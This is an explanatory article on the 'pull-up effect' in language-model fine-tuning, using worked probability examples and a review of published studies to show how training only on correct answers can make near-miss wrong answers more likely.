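# The pull-up effect: why training a language model only on correct answers can make wrong answers more likely

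## What does it mean for training on right answers to raise wrong ones?

The pull-up effect is a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing language model to a task. Fine-tuning on a correct response makes that response more probable, but it can also make similar responses more probable, including some that are wrong. Interest in the effect comes mostly from mathematics and similar subjects, where developers often train a model only on correct solutions and a wrong solution may differ from a right one in a single step.

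### How a model assigns probability to an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Written out one token at a time, the standard formula, which *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) also uses, is

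$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and y is a response with tokens y_1 to y_T. Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The model computes these probabilities from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over tokens called the log-likelihood of the response. The log-likelihood is zero when the response is certain and grows more negative as the response becomes less likely.

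*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) quotes a school math problem in which Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The task is to find how many she sold in all. A correct response might be "In May she sold 48 / 2 = 24, so the total is 48 + 24 = 72." A model that misreads "half as many" might write "In May she sold 48 × 2 = 96, so the total is 48 + 96 = 144." The correct or preferred response is usually written y+, and the wrong or rejected one y−. Here, both begin with "In May she sold 48", which is their shared prefix. The next token, "/" in y+ and "×" in y−, is the fork.

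Suppose the model gives the shared prefix a probability of 0.25. At the fork, it gives "/" a probability of 0.5 and "×" a probability of 0.25. After either token, the rest of the response has probability 0.8. The correct response then has probability 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10, and the wrong one has probability 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Their log-likelihoods are about −2.3 and −3.0, so the margin between them is about 0.7.

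The response ending in 144 is a near miss, meaning a wrong response that is plausible and close to a correct one. Real models readily produce near misses. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, give an example in which the model Qwen3-8B was asked to count the rectangles that the dots of a four-by-four grid can form. It described the method correctly and noted the four rows and four columns, but then chose two lines out of five in each direction instead of two out of four, and got 100 instead of 36. Such errors can be hard to spot. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes deliberately generated wrong solutions whose reasoning scored close to that of correct ones. Most of their faults were a false fact or a misapplied theorem in an otherwise coherent argument, whereas ordinary wrong samples mostly contained logical errors.

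### Training on correct responses only

The basic method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Someone supplies prompts with model answers, and training adjusts the parameters so as to raise the log-likelihood of those answers. The quantity that training minimises, the loss, is simply the log-likelihood with its sign reversed:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(y^+ \mid x)$$

Statisticians call this maximum-likelihood training. The loss uses the probability of each token given the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have written different ones. Some versions, such as the one in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also divide by the number of tokens so that long answers do not weigh more than short ones. In every version the loss includes only y+, not the response ending in 144.

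The model can also write its own training answers. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), it writes several responses to each question, a checker keeps the correct ones, and the model is then trained on those with SFT. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) uses a typical version. The current model writes five responses per question, and the procedure picks one of the correct ones at random as the training target. If none is correct, it skips the question for that round. After one pass of fine-tuning, the process repeats with the updated model, for up to 15 rounds. Researchers call this data on-policy because it comes from the model being trained. Where no checker exists, a second model can score the responses and the procedure keeps those with the highest scores, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. "Correct" then only means "highly rated". Even with a checker, it usually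 means only that the final answer matches the known one, so a solution that reaches the correct answer of 72 through bad reasoning still passes.

SFT on correct answers and RFT are both forms of positive-only training, in which the training signal comes only from correct or preferred responses. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) presents leaving out wrong responses as the simple way to keep training stable, given the known risk that training to make them less likely can wreck a model. The paper also notes that correct responses are scarce on hard problems, and that leaving out the wrong ones wastes the effort spent generating them.

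### Where the probability comes from

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so raising the probability of one response must lower the combined probability of the rest. If the solution ending in 72 goes from 10% to 30%, the other responses must lose 20 percentage points in total. This fall is called push-down, and it happens whatever the training data. At first sight, then, training only on correct answers should make wrong answers less likely.

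However, the arithmetic fixes only the total, not which responses lose probability. Besides the one near miss, the model might write countless other things about Natalia's clips, such as the same correct solution in other words, a bare "72", a different mistake, a refusal, or nonsense. Any of these could lose probability, and the near miss could gain while the rest shrink.

The responses that lose probability can also be correct. *TMS* (2026) argues that SFT on a single reference answer gives no support to other valid answers and can therefore suppress them. Its theoretical section claims only that the training signal is one-sided, not that suppression always happens. One correct response may therefore gain probability partly because other correct responses lose it. In that case, training has changed how the model words its answers more than how it does the arithmetic.

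### A likelier wrong answer and a worse model

The statement that training on right answers "raises wrong ones" can carry three meanings, and discussions of the effect often run them together:

- A given wrong response, such as the one ending in 144, is more likely after training than it was before.
- The wrong response does not fall, or falls by less than the developer wanted.
- The model makes more mistakes.

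As an outcome, pull-up means that a wrong response ends up more likely than it was at the start. A wrong response that drops from 5% to 4% has not been pulled up, even if the developer hoped for 1%. A rise in one wrong response also doesn't necessarily mean that the model makes more mistakes, because that depends on the total probability of all wrong responses. The invented figures below, which continue the clips problem, show how freely the probability of one wrong response and the total can vary.

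| | Trained solution | Near miss | Other correct responses | Other wrong responses | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 5% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| Near miss rises, fewer mistakes | 30% | 8% | 32% | 30% | 62% |
| Near miss rises, more mistakes | 20% | 15% | 25% | 40% | 45% |
| Near miss falls slightly, fewer mistakes | 30% | 4% | 32% | 34% | 62% |
| Near miss falls slightly, more mistakes | 20% | 4% | 24% | 52% | 44% |

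A wider margin does not guarantee more correct answers either. In the bottom row, the trained solution goes from twice to five times as likely as the near miss, yet the model answers correctly less often than it did at the start.

Experiments have found pull-up even as accuracy improves. Pang and colleagues found that wrong solutions became more likely during SFT on correct ones, while accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 55.6% to 65.2%. Lin and Han report the same combination on harder mathematics, with average accuracy rising from 46.8% to 50.5%.

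The percentages in the table are far too high for any single text of realistic length. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024), SFT raised the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses from about −130 to about −90. At those values, a typical response becomes more than 10^17 times as likely but still has a probability below one in 10^39, so nobody would ever see the model produce that exact text. The same is true of a wrong response whose probability has risen by a large factor. Its rise matters to users only if it reflects a broader change, such as a growing tendency to double where the problem calls for halving.

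Pang and colleagues tracked the log-likelihoods of solutions to training problems but counted mistakes on a separate set of test problems. Connecting the two results requires an assumption about how the change in likelihoods carries over to problems the model has not trained on.

### The history of the term

Two groups observed this effect before it had a name. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on the preferred replies from a collection of paired replies, and found that the rejected replies became likelier too. They attributed this to the loss, which has no term that penalises rejected replies. In their data, a rejected reply was the less preferred of a pair, not necessarily a wrong one. Pang and colleagues observed the same effect in solutions with wrong final answers, and noted that Hong and colleagues had reported it at about the same time. They suggested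 it as one reason why SFT did worse than a method that also trained on the wrong solutions as examples of what to avoid.

The term "pulled up" comes from Ren and Sutherland, whose paper appeared at ICLR in 2025 and won one of the conference's three Outstanding Paper awards (ICLR, 2025). They use the term broadly. Their first example is a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 pulls up the probability of the label "4" for other images of a 4, as intended, but also for similar-looking images of other digits, such as a 9. They apply the same term to text. Training on a response puts the main upward pressure on that response and a weaker, indirect pressure on whatever the model treats as similar, including good paraphrases.

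Pull-up here means upward pressure on a response's probability. A response under this pressure can still become less likely if the push-down on everything outside the training target is stronger. Ren and Sutherland describe the behaviour of most responses as a trade-off between the two. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), builds on their paper and calls the method force analysis. It explicitly compares the method to physics, where the direction in which an object moves depends on all the forces acting on it.

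Lin and Han narrowed the term in March 2026. They credit it to Ren and Sutherland, but use "the 'pull-up' effect" for a failure they consider inherent in positive-only training, in which erroneous responses become more likely along with correct ones. They measure it by the implicit reward, which is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. A positive value means that the response has become more likely, so the measure fits the narrow sense exactly.

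Lin and Han's data made the effect unusually likely. A stronger model had corrected Qwen3-8B's wrong solutions with as few changes as possible, so each correct response shared most of its text with a wrong one. For such pairs, they write, raising the correct response "inevitably boosts" the wrong one. This is a stronger claim than the account they borrow from, in which the outcome depends on the balance of pressures and rejected responses rose a little early in training, then fell. Lin and Han also take the rise as a sign that the model fails to distinguish sharply between right and wrong at the point where the two responses diverge. It may be, but a rise alone cannot establish this, since in the table's second row the near miss gains three points even as the trained solution's lead over it grows.

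## How can probability flow to a wrong answer that was never trained on?

Two of the ways a wrong answer can gain probability follow from arithmetic alone. At a single token, training can lower the probability of the most likely wrong token so sharply that a less likely wrong token gains probability. Across whole responses, when a correct and a wrong solution start with the same words, making those words more likely raises the probability of both solutions.

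### One training step at one token

At each position, a language model first computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i and p_i is its probability. SFT tries to raise the log-probability of the target, which is the token that comes next in the training response. Writing t for the target, the formula above gives

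$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

If the target's own logit goes up slightly, this quantity rises at a rate of 1 − p_t. If the logit of some other token i goes up, the quantity falls at a rate of p_i, because z_i is part of the sum. A training step moves each logit in proportion to its effect:

$$\Delta z_t = s\,(1 - p_t), \qquad \Delta z_i = -s\,p_i \ \text{ for every other token } i$$

The number s is the step size. Ren and Sutherland derive this update exactly for a classifier in which training changes only the last layer. In a full language model, different positions share parameters, so the formula describes only the direct push at one position.

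The target's logit therefore goes up and every other logit goes down, with the logits of the most likely wrong tokens falling the most. At s = 1, the logit of a wrong token with probability 0.3 falls by 0.3, and the logit of one with probability 0.001 falls by 0.001.

The absolute changes in all the logits add up to 2s(1 − p_t). *GAW-PO* (2026) points out, in an analysis of preference training, that this total is close to zero when the model already predicts the target with confidence, so a few surprising tokens dominate the training signal. Most tokens in a fluent solution are easy to predict, so SFT makes much of its change to the logits at the few positions where the model would probably have written something else.

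### The "no penalty" explanation

Hong and colleagues argued that rejected replies become more likely because the SFT loss doesn't directly penalize them. The loss at each token, usually called cross-entropy, is written as a sum over the whole vocabulary, with each token's log-probability multiplied by one if it is the target and by zero if it is not. Since every wrong token is multiplied by zero, in their view, the loss gives "no direct penalty or compensation for the logits of non-answer tokens".

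The formula for cross-entropy loss includes only the correct token's log-probability, but its gradient also affects the wrong tokens. The correct token's log-probability depends on every logit through the softmax sum, so training pushes each wrong token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability. *SNCE* (2026), a paper on models that generate images as sequences of tokens, argues that this penalty can be too harsh. A well-trained image model often gives high probability to tokens that nearly match the right one, and cross-entropy penalises these most.

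*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) contrasts reinforcement learning, which often penalises wrong choices explicitly, with cross-entropy, which suppresses them implicitly because the probabilities must sum to one.

Hong and colleagues' conclusion would not follow even if their premise held. If training raised only the target's logit, the softmax sum would grow and every wrong token's probability would shrink by the same factor. A wrong token at that position can become more likely only because training also penalizes the other logits, and does so unevenly.

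### How one wrong token can gain

Consider a model that nearly always misreads the problem about Natalia's clips. After "In May she sold 48", it gives "×" a probability of 0.90 and "−" a probability of 0.09, the latter as the start of "48 − 2 = 46". The correct "/" gets only 0.01. Training on a solution that continues with "/" then has the following effect, for a single step with s = 1:

| Next token | Before | Change in logit | After |
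|---|---|---|---|
| "/" (target) | 0.01 | +0.99 | 0.057 |
| "×" | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.770 |
| "−" | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.173 |

Multiplying each old probability by e raised to the change in its logit gives 0.027, 0.366 and 0.082. These add up to only 0.475, mostly because "×" has shrunk so much. Dividing by 0.475 makes the probabilities sum to one again and more than doubles each of them. The probability of "−" therefore falls by about 9% and then more than doubles, ending at nearly twice its original value. It gains more percentage points than the target's probability does (8.3 against 4.7), although the training solution does not contain "−".

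The combined probability of the wrong tokens still falls, from 0.99 to 0.943. This happens at any step size, since the target's logit is the only one that goes up. ("Wrong" here just means "not the target". The loss treats a token that would begin an equally good solution in the same way as one that begins an error. Even "×" could have continued as "48 × 0.5 = 24".)

A general condition tells us which tokens rise. For a small step, the change in a token's log-probability is the change in its own logit minus the average change over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

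$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j$$

Putting in the updates from above gives, for a wrong token i,

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx s\left(\sum_j p_j^2 - p_t - p_i\right)$$

The token rises when the bracket is positive. Moving the target's own square to the other side, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{j \neq t} p_j^2 > p_i + p_t(1 - p_t)$$

*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent condition for on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and a teacher model scores each token.

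*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) explains that the sum of squared probabilities over all tokens is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution produce the same token, so it measures how concentrated the distribution is. A wrong token becomes more likely if this chance is greater than its own probability plus the target's. In the example, the chance is about 0.82, so "−" rises because its probability plus the target's is 0.10, while "×" falls because the same sum is 0.91.

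The likeliest wrong token always loses probability, because its logit drops the furthest. If the target is already the likeliest token, every wrong token loses probability. This route therefore requires a position where the model strongly prefers one wrong token, and it can raise the probability only of less likely wrong tokens. For example, it can make a model that doubles more likely to subtract, but not more likely to double.

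With larger steps a token must still meet the condition in order to rise, but meeting it is no longer enough, since a very large step gives nearly all the probability to the target. Repeating the step eventually does the same:

| Steps taken | "/" (target) | "×" | "−" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.770 | 0.173 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.551 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.495 | 0.322 | 0.182 |
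| 4 | 0.680 | 0.194 | 0.126 |
| 5 | 0.776 | 0.132 | 0.092 |
| 6 | 0.829 | 0.099 | 0.072 |

The probability of "−" rises to two and a half times its starting value, then falls below where it started by the sixth step. Ren and Sutherland saw a similar rise and fall in the rejected responses they tracked, and attributed the rise to those responses' similarity to the trained response. That may well be right for whole responses, but a curve of this shape can also appear at a single position without any similarity between the tokens, so the shape alone does not identify the cause.

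The three-token example follows from Ren and Sutherland's own update formula, but it is an exception to some descriptions of cross-entropy, including theirs. They simulated a 50-class classifier and reported that a step towards one class pushes down all the others, a trend they found quite consistent across settings. *Diversity or Precision?* likewise states that competing tokens must decrease. Both are right about the total probability of the competing tokens, and often about the individual tokens too.

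*KLOD* (2026), a paper on editing single facts in a language model, describes this more accurately: cross-entropy raises the target's probability but does not control how the remaining probability is shared out. In the example, "×" starts out ten times as likely as "−" but is only about four and a half times as likely after one step. *KLOD* adds a loss term that keeps such proportions close to their values before the edit.

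The total probability of the correct answers can also rise while some of them become less likely. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which the model samples a group of answers and learns from their scores. They simulated a choice among 128,000 possible answers, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of the correct answers rose at every group size they tried. At intermediate group sizes, however, that probability became concentrated on some of the correct answers, and many others ended up less likely than at the start.

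How often a wrong token gains probability this way depends partly on where the training solutions come from. A person or a stronger model may well write a token to which the trained model assigns a very low probability. In RFT the model writes its own solutions, so a token with a probability of 0.01 appears in only about one in a hundred samples that reach that position. But the correctness check can make such tokens more common in the training data. If "/" is the only token that leads to 72, every solution that reaches this position and passes the check will contain it.

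Predictions for a single position also don't always hold in ordinary training, where many positions affect the same parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that a trained token almost always moved in the intended direction when the update covered one position, but only about half the time in ordinary training.

### When both responses begin the same way

The second route starts from the fact that a response's probability is a product. Write h for the shared prefix of the correct response y+ and the wrong response y−, and s+ and s− for their endings, starting at the fork. Then

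$$\log P(y^{+} \mid x) = \log P(h \mid x) + \log P(s^{+} \mid h, x)$$

$$\log P(y^{-} \mid x) = \log P(h \mid x) + \log P(s^{-} \mid h, x)$$

Lin and Han use this split to explain why wrong responses rose in their experiments. Training on y+ follows the gradient of its log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters θ, which splits in the same way:

$$\nabla_\theta \log P(y^{+} \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \log P(h \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log P(s^{+} \mid h, x)$$

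The first term on the right is also part of the gradient for y−, so any change training makes to the prefix's probability affects both responses equally.

Take the clips problem again with new numbers, where the right ending leads to 72 and the wrong one to 144.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Right ending, given the prefix | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Wrong ending, given the prefix | 0.50 | 0.35 |
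| Whole correct response | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Whole wrong response | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The wrong response became almost three times as likely even though the model improved at the fork, where the wrong ending used to be more likely than the right one and is now less likely. This happened because the response's opening became four times as likely, while its ending lost less than a third of its probability. To keep the whole response from becoming more likely, training would have had to cut the probability of the wrong ending to a quarter of its starting value, from 0.50 to 0.125.

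The extra 0.30 probability for the prefix came from other openings, such as "Half of 48 is" or "First, find the number for May". Whether the change leads to more mistakes depends on how often those openings led to the right answer.

The effect is stronger when the shared prefix is long. Suppose that the two solutions share their first 200 tokens, and that training raises the probability of each of these tokens from 0.90 to 0.909. Each token gains only 1%, but the whole prefix becomes about 7.3 times as likely. To cancel this gain, the wrong ending would have to become 7.3 times less likely given the prefix. When a long mathematical solution goes wrong late, a large rise in its probability may therefore come from many small gains on tokens that contain no error.

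Lin and Han's minimally corrected pairs favour this route. To ensure that the original and corrected versions of each solution overlapped, they found the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, and discarded the pair if this sequence covered less than 40% of the corrected version.

Their measure of overlap, however, counts matching text after the first correction as well as the shared prefix. Suppose that both solutions end with "so the total is", but these words follow 24 in one and 96 in the other. The model then computes the probabilities of these words from different preceding text, so the shared term in the gradient does not cover them. If training on the words in one solution raises their probability in the other, it does so through the parameters that all positions share.

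### What happens at the fork and after it

A wrong response has three parts, and training on the correct response affects each differently. It directly raises the probability of the prefix the two responses share. At the fork, where they first differ, it usually lowers the probability of the wrong token, which competes with the correct one. SFT doesn't directly raise or lower the probabilities of the wrong response's tokens after the fork, because the loss covers only positions in the correct response. In the clips problem, no training example contains "48 × 2", so the loss never includes the probability of "= 96" coming next.

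Hong and colleagues' explanation is partly right, because cross-entropy penalises wrong tokens only as alternatives to the target token at each position in the correct response. A rejected response may run to hundreds of tokens, but at most one of them, the first that differs from the correct response, directly receives that penalty. A loss term that lowers the probability of the whole rejected response, such as the one they added, may therefore still be useful, even though their account of cross-entropy doesn't match its gradient.

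The rise of the shared prefix cannot support Lin and Han's further claim that the model "fails to establish a sharp decision boundary" at the fork, because the prefix cancels out of the margin:

$$\log P(y^{+} \mid x) - \log P(y^{-} \mid x) = \log P(s^{+} \mid h, x) - \log P(s^{-} \mid h, x)$$

The margin depends only on the endings, so a change in the prefix's probability doesn't show how well the model separates them. In the example above, the margin rises from about −0.5 to +0.4 even though the wrong response becomes nearly three times as likely. The model could still fail where the responses diverge, for instance if the wrong ending also became more likely, but showing this requires measuring the endings' probabilities.

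Lin and Han's implicit rewards offer a partial check. The reward of the correct response minus that of the wrong one is a constant times the change in the margin, so the prefix doesn't affect it. If this difference grows during training, the model is separating the two endings better than it did at the start, even when both rewards rise.

The two routes can also combine. Suppose the prefix's probability again rises from 0.10 to 0.40, but the probabilities at the fork change as they did in the first training step of the model that nearly always doubles. The rest of each ending stays the same. The response that subtracts becomes 7.7 times as likely, since both its prefix and its fork token gained probability. The response that doubles becomes 3.4 times as likely, even though its fork token lost probability. The correct response becomes almost 23 times as likely, but the probability of "/" after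 the shared prefix is still below 6%.

Neither route explains every case of pull-up. Two chat replies to the same message may diverge almost immediately. In Ren's example, one begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe". Their shared prefix is a single word, so it can contribute very little, and the uneven penalty can raise the rejected reply's probability only at the token where the two diverge. If the rest of the rejected reply also becomes more likely, the cause must be the shared parameters.

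## Why do similar answers rise together?

A language model computes all its predictions from the same parameters, so a training step that changes one prediction also changes many others. This is the third way a wrong answer can gain probability. Unlike a shared prefix or an uneven penalty at the fork, it can raise the probability of a wrong response's tokens after the fork, or of a wrong answer to a different question.

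### How one training step reaches another context

Ren and Sutherland worked out how a single training step on one example changes the model's predictions elsewhere. For a language model, "elsewhere" means another context, where a context is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far. Let u be the context that the training step uses and o some other context. For a small learning rate η,

$$\Delta \log P(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta \; A(o) \; K(o,u) \; G(u)$$

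The left side lists the change in log-probability of every token in the vocabulary. The right side has three factors, which are easiest to follow from right to left:

- G is the error signal. It is the list of the model's current probabilities in context u, minus one for the target token. A target with probability 0.5 has an entry of −0.5, and a wrong token with probability 0.4 has an entry of +0.4. The minus sign in front of the formula turns these into a push up and a push down.
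- K is the kernel, which measures how alike the two contexts are to the model. It multiplies the gradients of the logits in o by the gradients of the logits in u. If the same parameters affect both sets of logits in the same way, K is large and most of the push carries over.
- A depends on the current predictions in o. It subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, so that the probabilities in o still sum to one.

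If o and u are the same context and each logit moves separately, the formula reduces to the update for a single token. In any other context, K determines how strongly the update affects the logits.

Suppose training uses the correct solution to Natalia's problem, in which "/" follows "48" because she sold half as many clips in May. In a second problem, she sold twice as many in May, so "×" is right. For simplicity, K is a single number that scales the push, and η is 1. Any remaining probability belongs to "−".

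| Context | Kernel | "/" before | "/" after | "×" before | "×" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many (trained) | 1 | 50% | 70% | 40% | 23% |
| Twice as many | 0.5 | 15% | 22% | 80% | 73% |
| Unrelated problem | 0 | 15% | 15% | 80% | 80% |

Training on a correct solution to one problem has made an error more likely in another. The kernel sets only how strong this influence is, and whether a token becomes more or less likely depends on the token. Training raised the probability of "/" in a similar context, so in the second problem "/" becomes more likely and "×" less likely, even though "×" is the right choice there.

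The same rule applies within the wrong solution to the original problem, the one that ends in 144. Its phrase "so the total is" probably becomes more likely, because the training solution uses the same words in a similar place. The number 96 after "48 × 2 =" probably becomes less likely, because in the most similar trained context the next token is 24. The solution's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its tokens, so gains on ordinary wording can make the whole solution more likely even as the numbers that make it wrong become less likely.

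For whole responses, Ren and Sutherland add up the influence of every position in the training response:

$$\Delta \log P(\cdot \mid o_m) \approx -\eta \; A(o_m) \sum_{l} K(o_m, u_l)\, G(u_l)$$

Here o_m is the context just before token m of the observed response, and u_l is the context just before token l of the training response. The formula is a first-order approximation that omits terms that shrink with the square of the learning rate, so it is accurate for one small step but less accurate over a long training run.

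The kernel compares gradients, and contexts that look alike to a person need not have similar gradients. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, proves that for models trained with squared error, fine-tuning must change the outputs on other inputs if their gradients overlap enough with those on the fine-tuning examples. Roughly, the average squared change on the other inputs is at least the average squared change on the fine-tuning examples, multiplied by the square of the overlap and a constant. Keeping the parameters close to their starting values doesn't remove this minimum. In the paper's experiments, gradient overlap predicted the changes on other inputs, but the distance between inputs did not. The experiments used linear and simple non-linear models rather than language models, and the guarantee weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows. The guarantee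 also covers only the size of the change, so the outputs could improve.

### Fours and nines

Ren and Sutherland first tried their formula on LeNet, a small image-recognition network, using the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. A single, deliberately large training step on a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, but hardly changed the predictions for a 0.

Over a longer run, training on 9s keeps raising the probability of the label "9" on images of a 4, and vice versa. When Ren and Sutherland averaged the network's predictions over each class, this effect stood out for the pairs 4 and 9, 5 and 3, and 8 and 5.

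Ren's thesis notes that these pairings are not quite symmetrical, because the error signal and the current predictions differ between the two digits. It also reports that the pattern gradually disappears as the network approaches convergence, probably because the training set contains many correctly labeled 9s, which eventually undo the confusion that the 4s cause. Positive-only training often has no equivalent of those 9s, because correct solutions don't show what follows a wrong step such as "48 × 2".

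### Whether similarity stays the same during training

The formula covers one step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. To reason about a whole run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. Ren suggests reading this as a claim about ranking. If training on a 4 affects 9s more than 0s now, it should still do so later. This assumption is weaker than the common theoretical one that the kernel itself hardly changes, which Ren and Sutherland think may be too strong for language models.

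They could check the assumption directly on digits. They computed the kernel on 20 images of each digit throughout a run of 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The kernel was messy for the first 30 or so epochs. After that, its size kept changing, but the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed much the same.

The same calculation is impractical for a language model. With a billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the gradients for a single position would contain 50 trillion numbers. Ren and Sutherland instead computed a lower bound on the size of the kernel, K. The change in log-probabilities cannot be larger than the product of the learning rate and the sizes of A, K and G, so dividing the observed change by the learning rate and the sizes of A and G gives the bound. It stayed fairly steady during fine-tuning.

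That is weaker support than the digit result. The kernel's true size could change considerably while its minimum stays the same. The minimum also comes from the same changes in log-probability that the kernel is supposed to explain, so it is not an independent check.

### What happened to similar replies during fine-tuning

To test whether language models behave as the formula suggests, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 models (0.5 and 1.8 billion) on 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. In both of these public datasets, each prompt comes with a preferred and a less preferred reply. SFT used only the preferred replies.

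They then picked 500 of the training prompts and assembled many other replies to each. In one example, the user wants to remove the smell of cigarettes from a room. The preferred reply asks what happened, while the rejected one asks the user to describe their situation. The other replies included rephrasings by ChatGPT, a reply to a different question, an arbitrary English sentence, and the preferred reply with its words shuffled. After every 25 updates (100 training examples), they recorded the average log-likelihood of each kind of reply.

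| Reply to the prompt | Log-likelihood during SFT |
|---|---|
| Preferred reply, used in training | Rises throughout |
| Rejected reply | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Rephrasings of the preferred reply | Rise slightly, then fall |
| Preferred reply to a question from the test set | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Arbitrary English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Preferred reply to another training question | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
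| Scrambled or random words | Falls throughout |

The paper shows the full set of curves for five of the six models, and the trends are similar in all of them.

Ren and Sutherland explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects, pull-up and push-down. All the ordinary English replies resemble the training reply to some degree, so at first the pull-up raises their probability. As the model learns to predict the training reply, the error signal shrinks and the pull-up weakens, until the push-down is stronger and their probability falls. Scrambled words resemble the training reply so little that only the push-down affects them, so their probability falls from the start.

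This explanation matches the shape of the curves, but parts of it are hard to reconcile with Ren and Sutherland's own formula. The kernel, K, multiplies the whole error signal, including the downward pushes. If the model treated scrambled text as unrelated to the training reply, K would be near zero and the probabilities of most scrambled tokens would hardly change, just as the predictions for a 0 hardly changed after training on a 4. They expected K to be very small for scrambled text, but the minimum they computed for it was large, particularly late in training, and the influence was strong and negative. A more natural reading is that training on fluent English carries over to scrambled text and makes the words that fit more likely at each position, which leaves less probability for words that don't.

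The requirement that the probabilities of whole replies sum to one also can't explain why other replies become less likely. Even after training, the exact text of a preferred reply is so improbable that all the other replies together lose almost nothing when its probability rises. The falls must happen token by token, and after the point where a reply diverges from the preferred one, they must, like the rises, come through the shared parameters.

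The fading of the pull-up raises a similar problem. The error signal drives both the upward and the downward pushes, so both should weaken as it shrinks. The kind of error that remains may change instead. Early in training, the model probably has most to learn about tone and format, which rejected replies and rephrasings share with the training replies. Later, the remaining errors concern the exact words of each reply, and learning those makes other wordings less likely. This would be close to ordinary overfitting, where a model first gets better at predicting unseen text and then gets worse as it memorises its training data. The averages in the table fit either explanation.

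Another of Ren and Sutherland's comparisons gives better evidence that similarity matters. As a baseline, they tracked the reply the model had given before fine-tuning, which becomes less likely as the model moves away from its starting point. The likelihood of rephrased preferred replies fell more slowly than this baseline, while that of rephrased rejected replies fell at about the same rate. When they trained Pythia-1.4B on the rejected replies instead, the pattern reversed. ChatGPT had written both sets of rephrasings from the same instructions, so a general shift in style cannot easily explain the reversal. But the effect was modest, because after the first few updates the favoured rephrasings were still becoming less likely, only more slowly than the others.

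Ren's thesis also finds evidence in when the curves turn downwards. The curve for preferred replies to test questions generally turned later than the one for arbitrary English sentences. Ren's explanation is that the test replies receive more pull-up because they are closer to the training replies. They are answers in a helpful tone, while the arbitrary sentences are mostly descriptions.

Style seems to strongly affect how similar two replies are to a model. Ren and Sutherland also trained on other kinds of reply and found that texts written by ChatGPT strongly influenced one another, even when their meanings differed. They also found that rephrasings that kept the format but changed the meaning usually had a higher log-likelihood than those that kept the meaning but changed the format, which they took as a sign that SFT may teach format more than meaning. This second finding is weak evidence,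 because the rephrasings that kept the format may have been more likely before training began. But if style does matter most, training on correct mathematical solutions could also make nearly correct ones more likely, because the two rarely differ in style or format.

### Answers that spread to other questions

Only one row of the table shows no later fall. It tracks the preferred reply to another training question, which kept gaining likelihood under the wrong prompt. Ren and Sutherland give two reasons for this. Like any fluent reply, it gains likelihood because it resembles the reply that belongs to the prompt. The model also trains on it directly as the answer to its own question, and some of that training carries over to the wrong prompt.

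They suggest this may explain some hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. After SFT, a model might answer one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another.

The likelihood of a whole reply is not a good test of this idea, because researchers compute it by feeding the model the reply's own tokens one at a time. By the twentieth token, the context contains nineteen tokens of a reply the model has trained on, and the model may be able to continue it whatever the prompt was. The log-likelihood can therefore rise a great deal even if the model has become no more likely to begin such a reply. A better test would measure the likelihood of the first few tokens, or of a single fact where a question calls for one.

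Ren's thesis limits the hypothesis to one type of hallucination from a 2025 classification by Ravichander and colleagues. In this type, the pretraining data contained either the false statement itself or a true one that the model takes out of context. The thesis gives the example of a model writing code that imports a function called "fscore" from scikit-learn, a Python library. No such function exists, but forum posts about the F1 score may have used the name informally. Ren expects the effect to be stronger when two prompts are similar and suggests that more explicit prompts might reduce it. The link to the experiment is still an analogy, because the "fscore" error would come from pretraining text, while the experiment tracked replies from the fine-tuning set.

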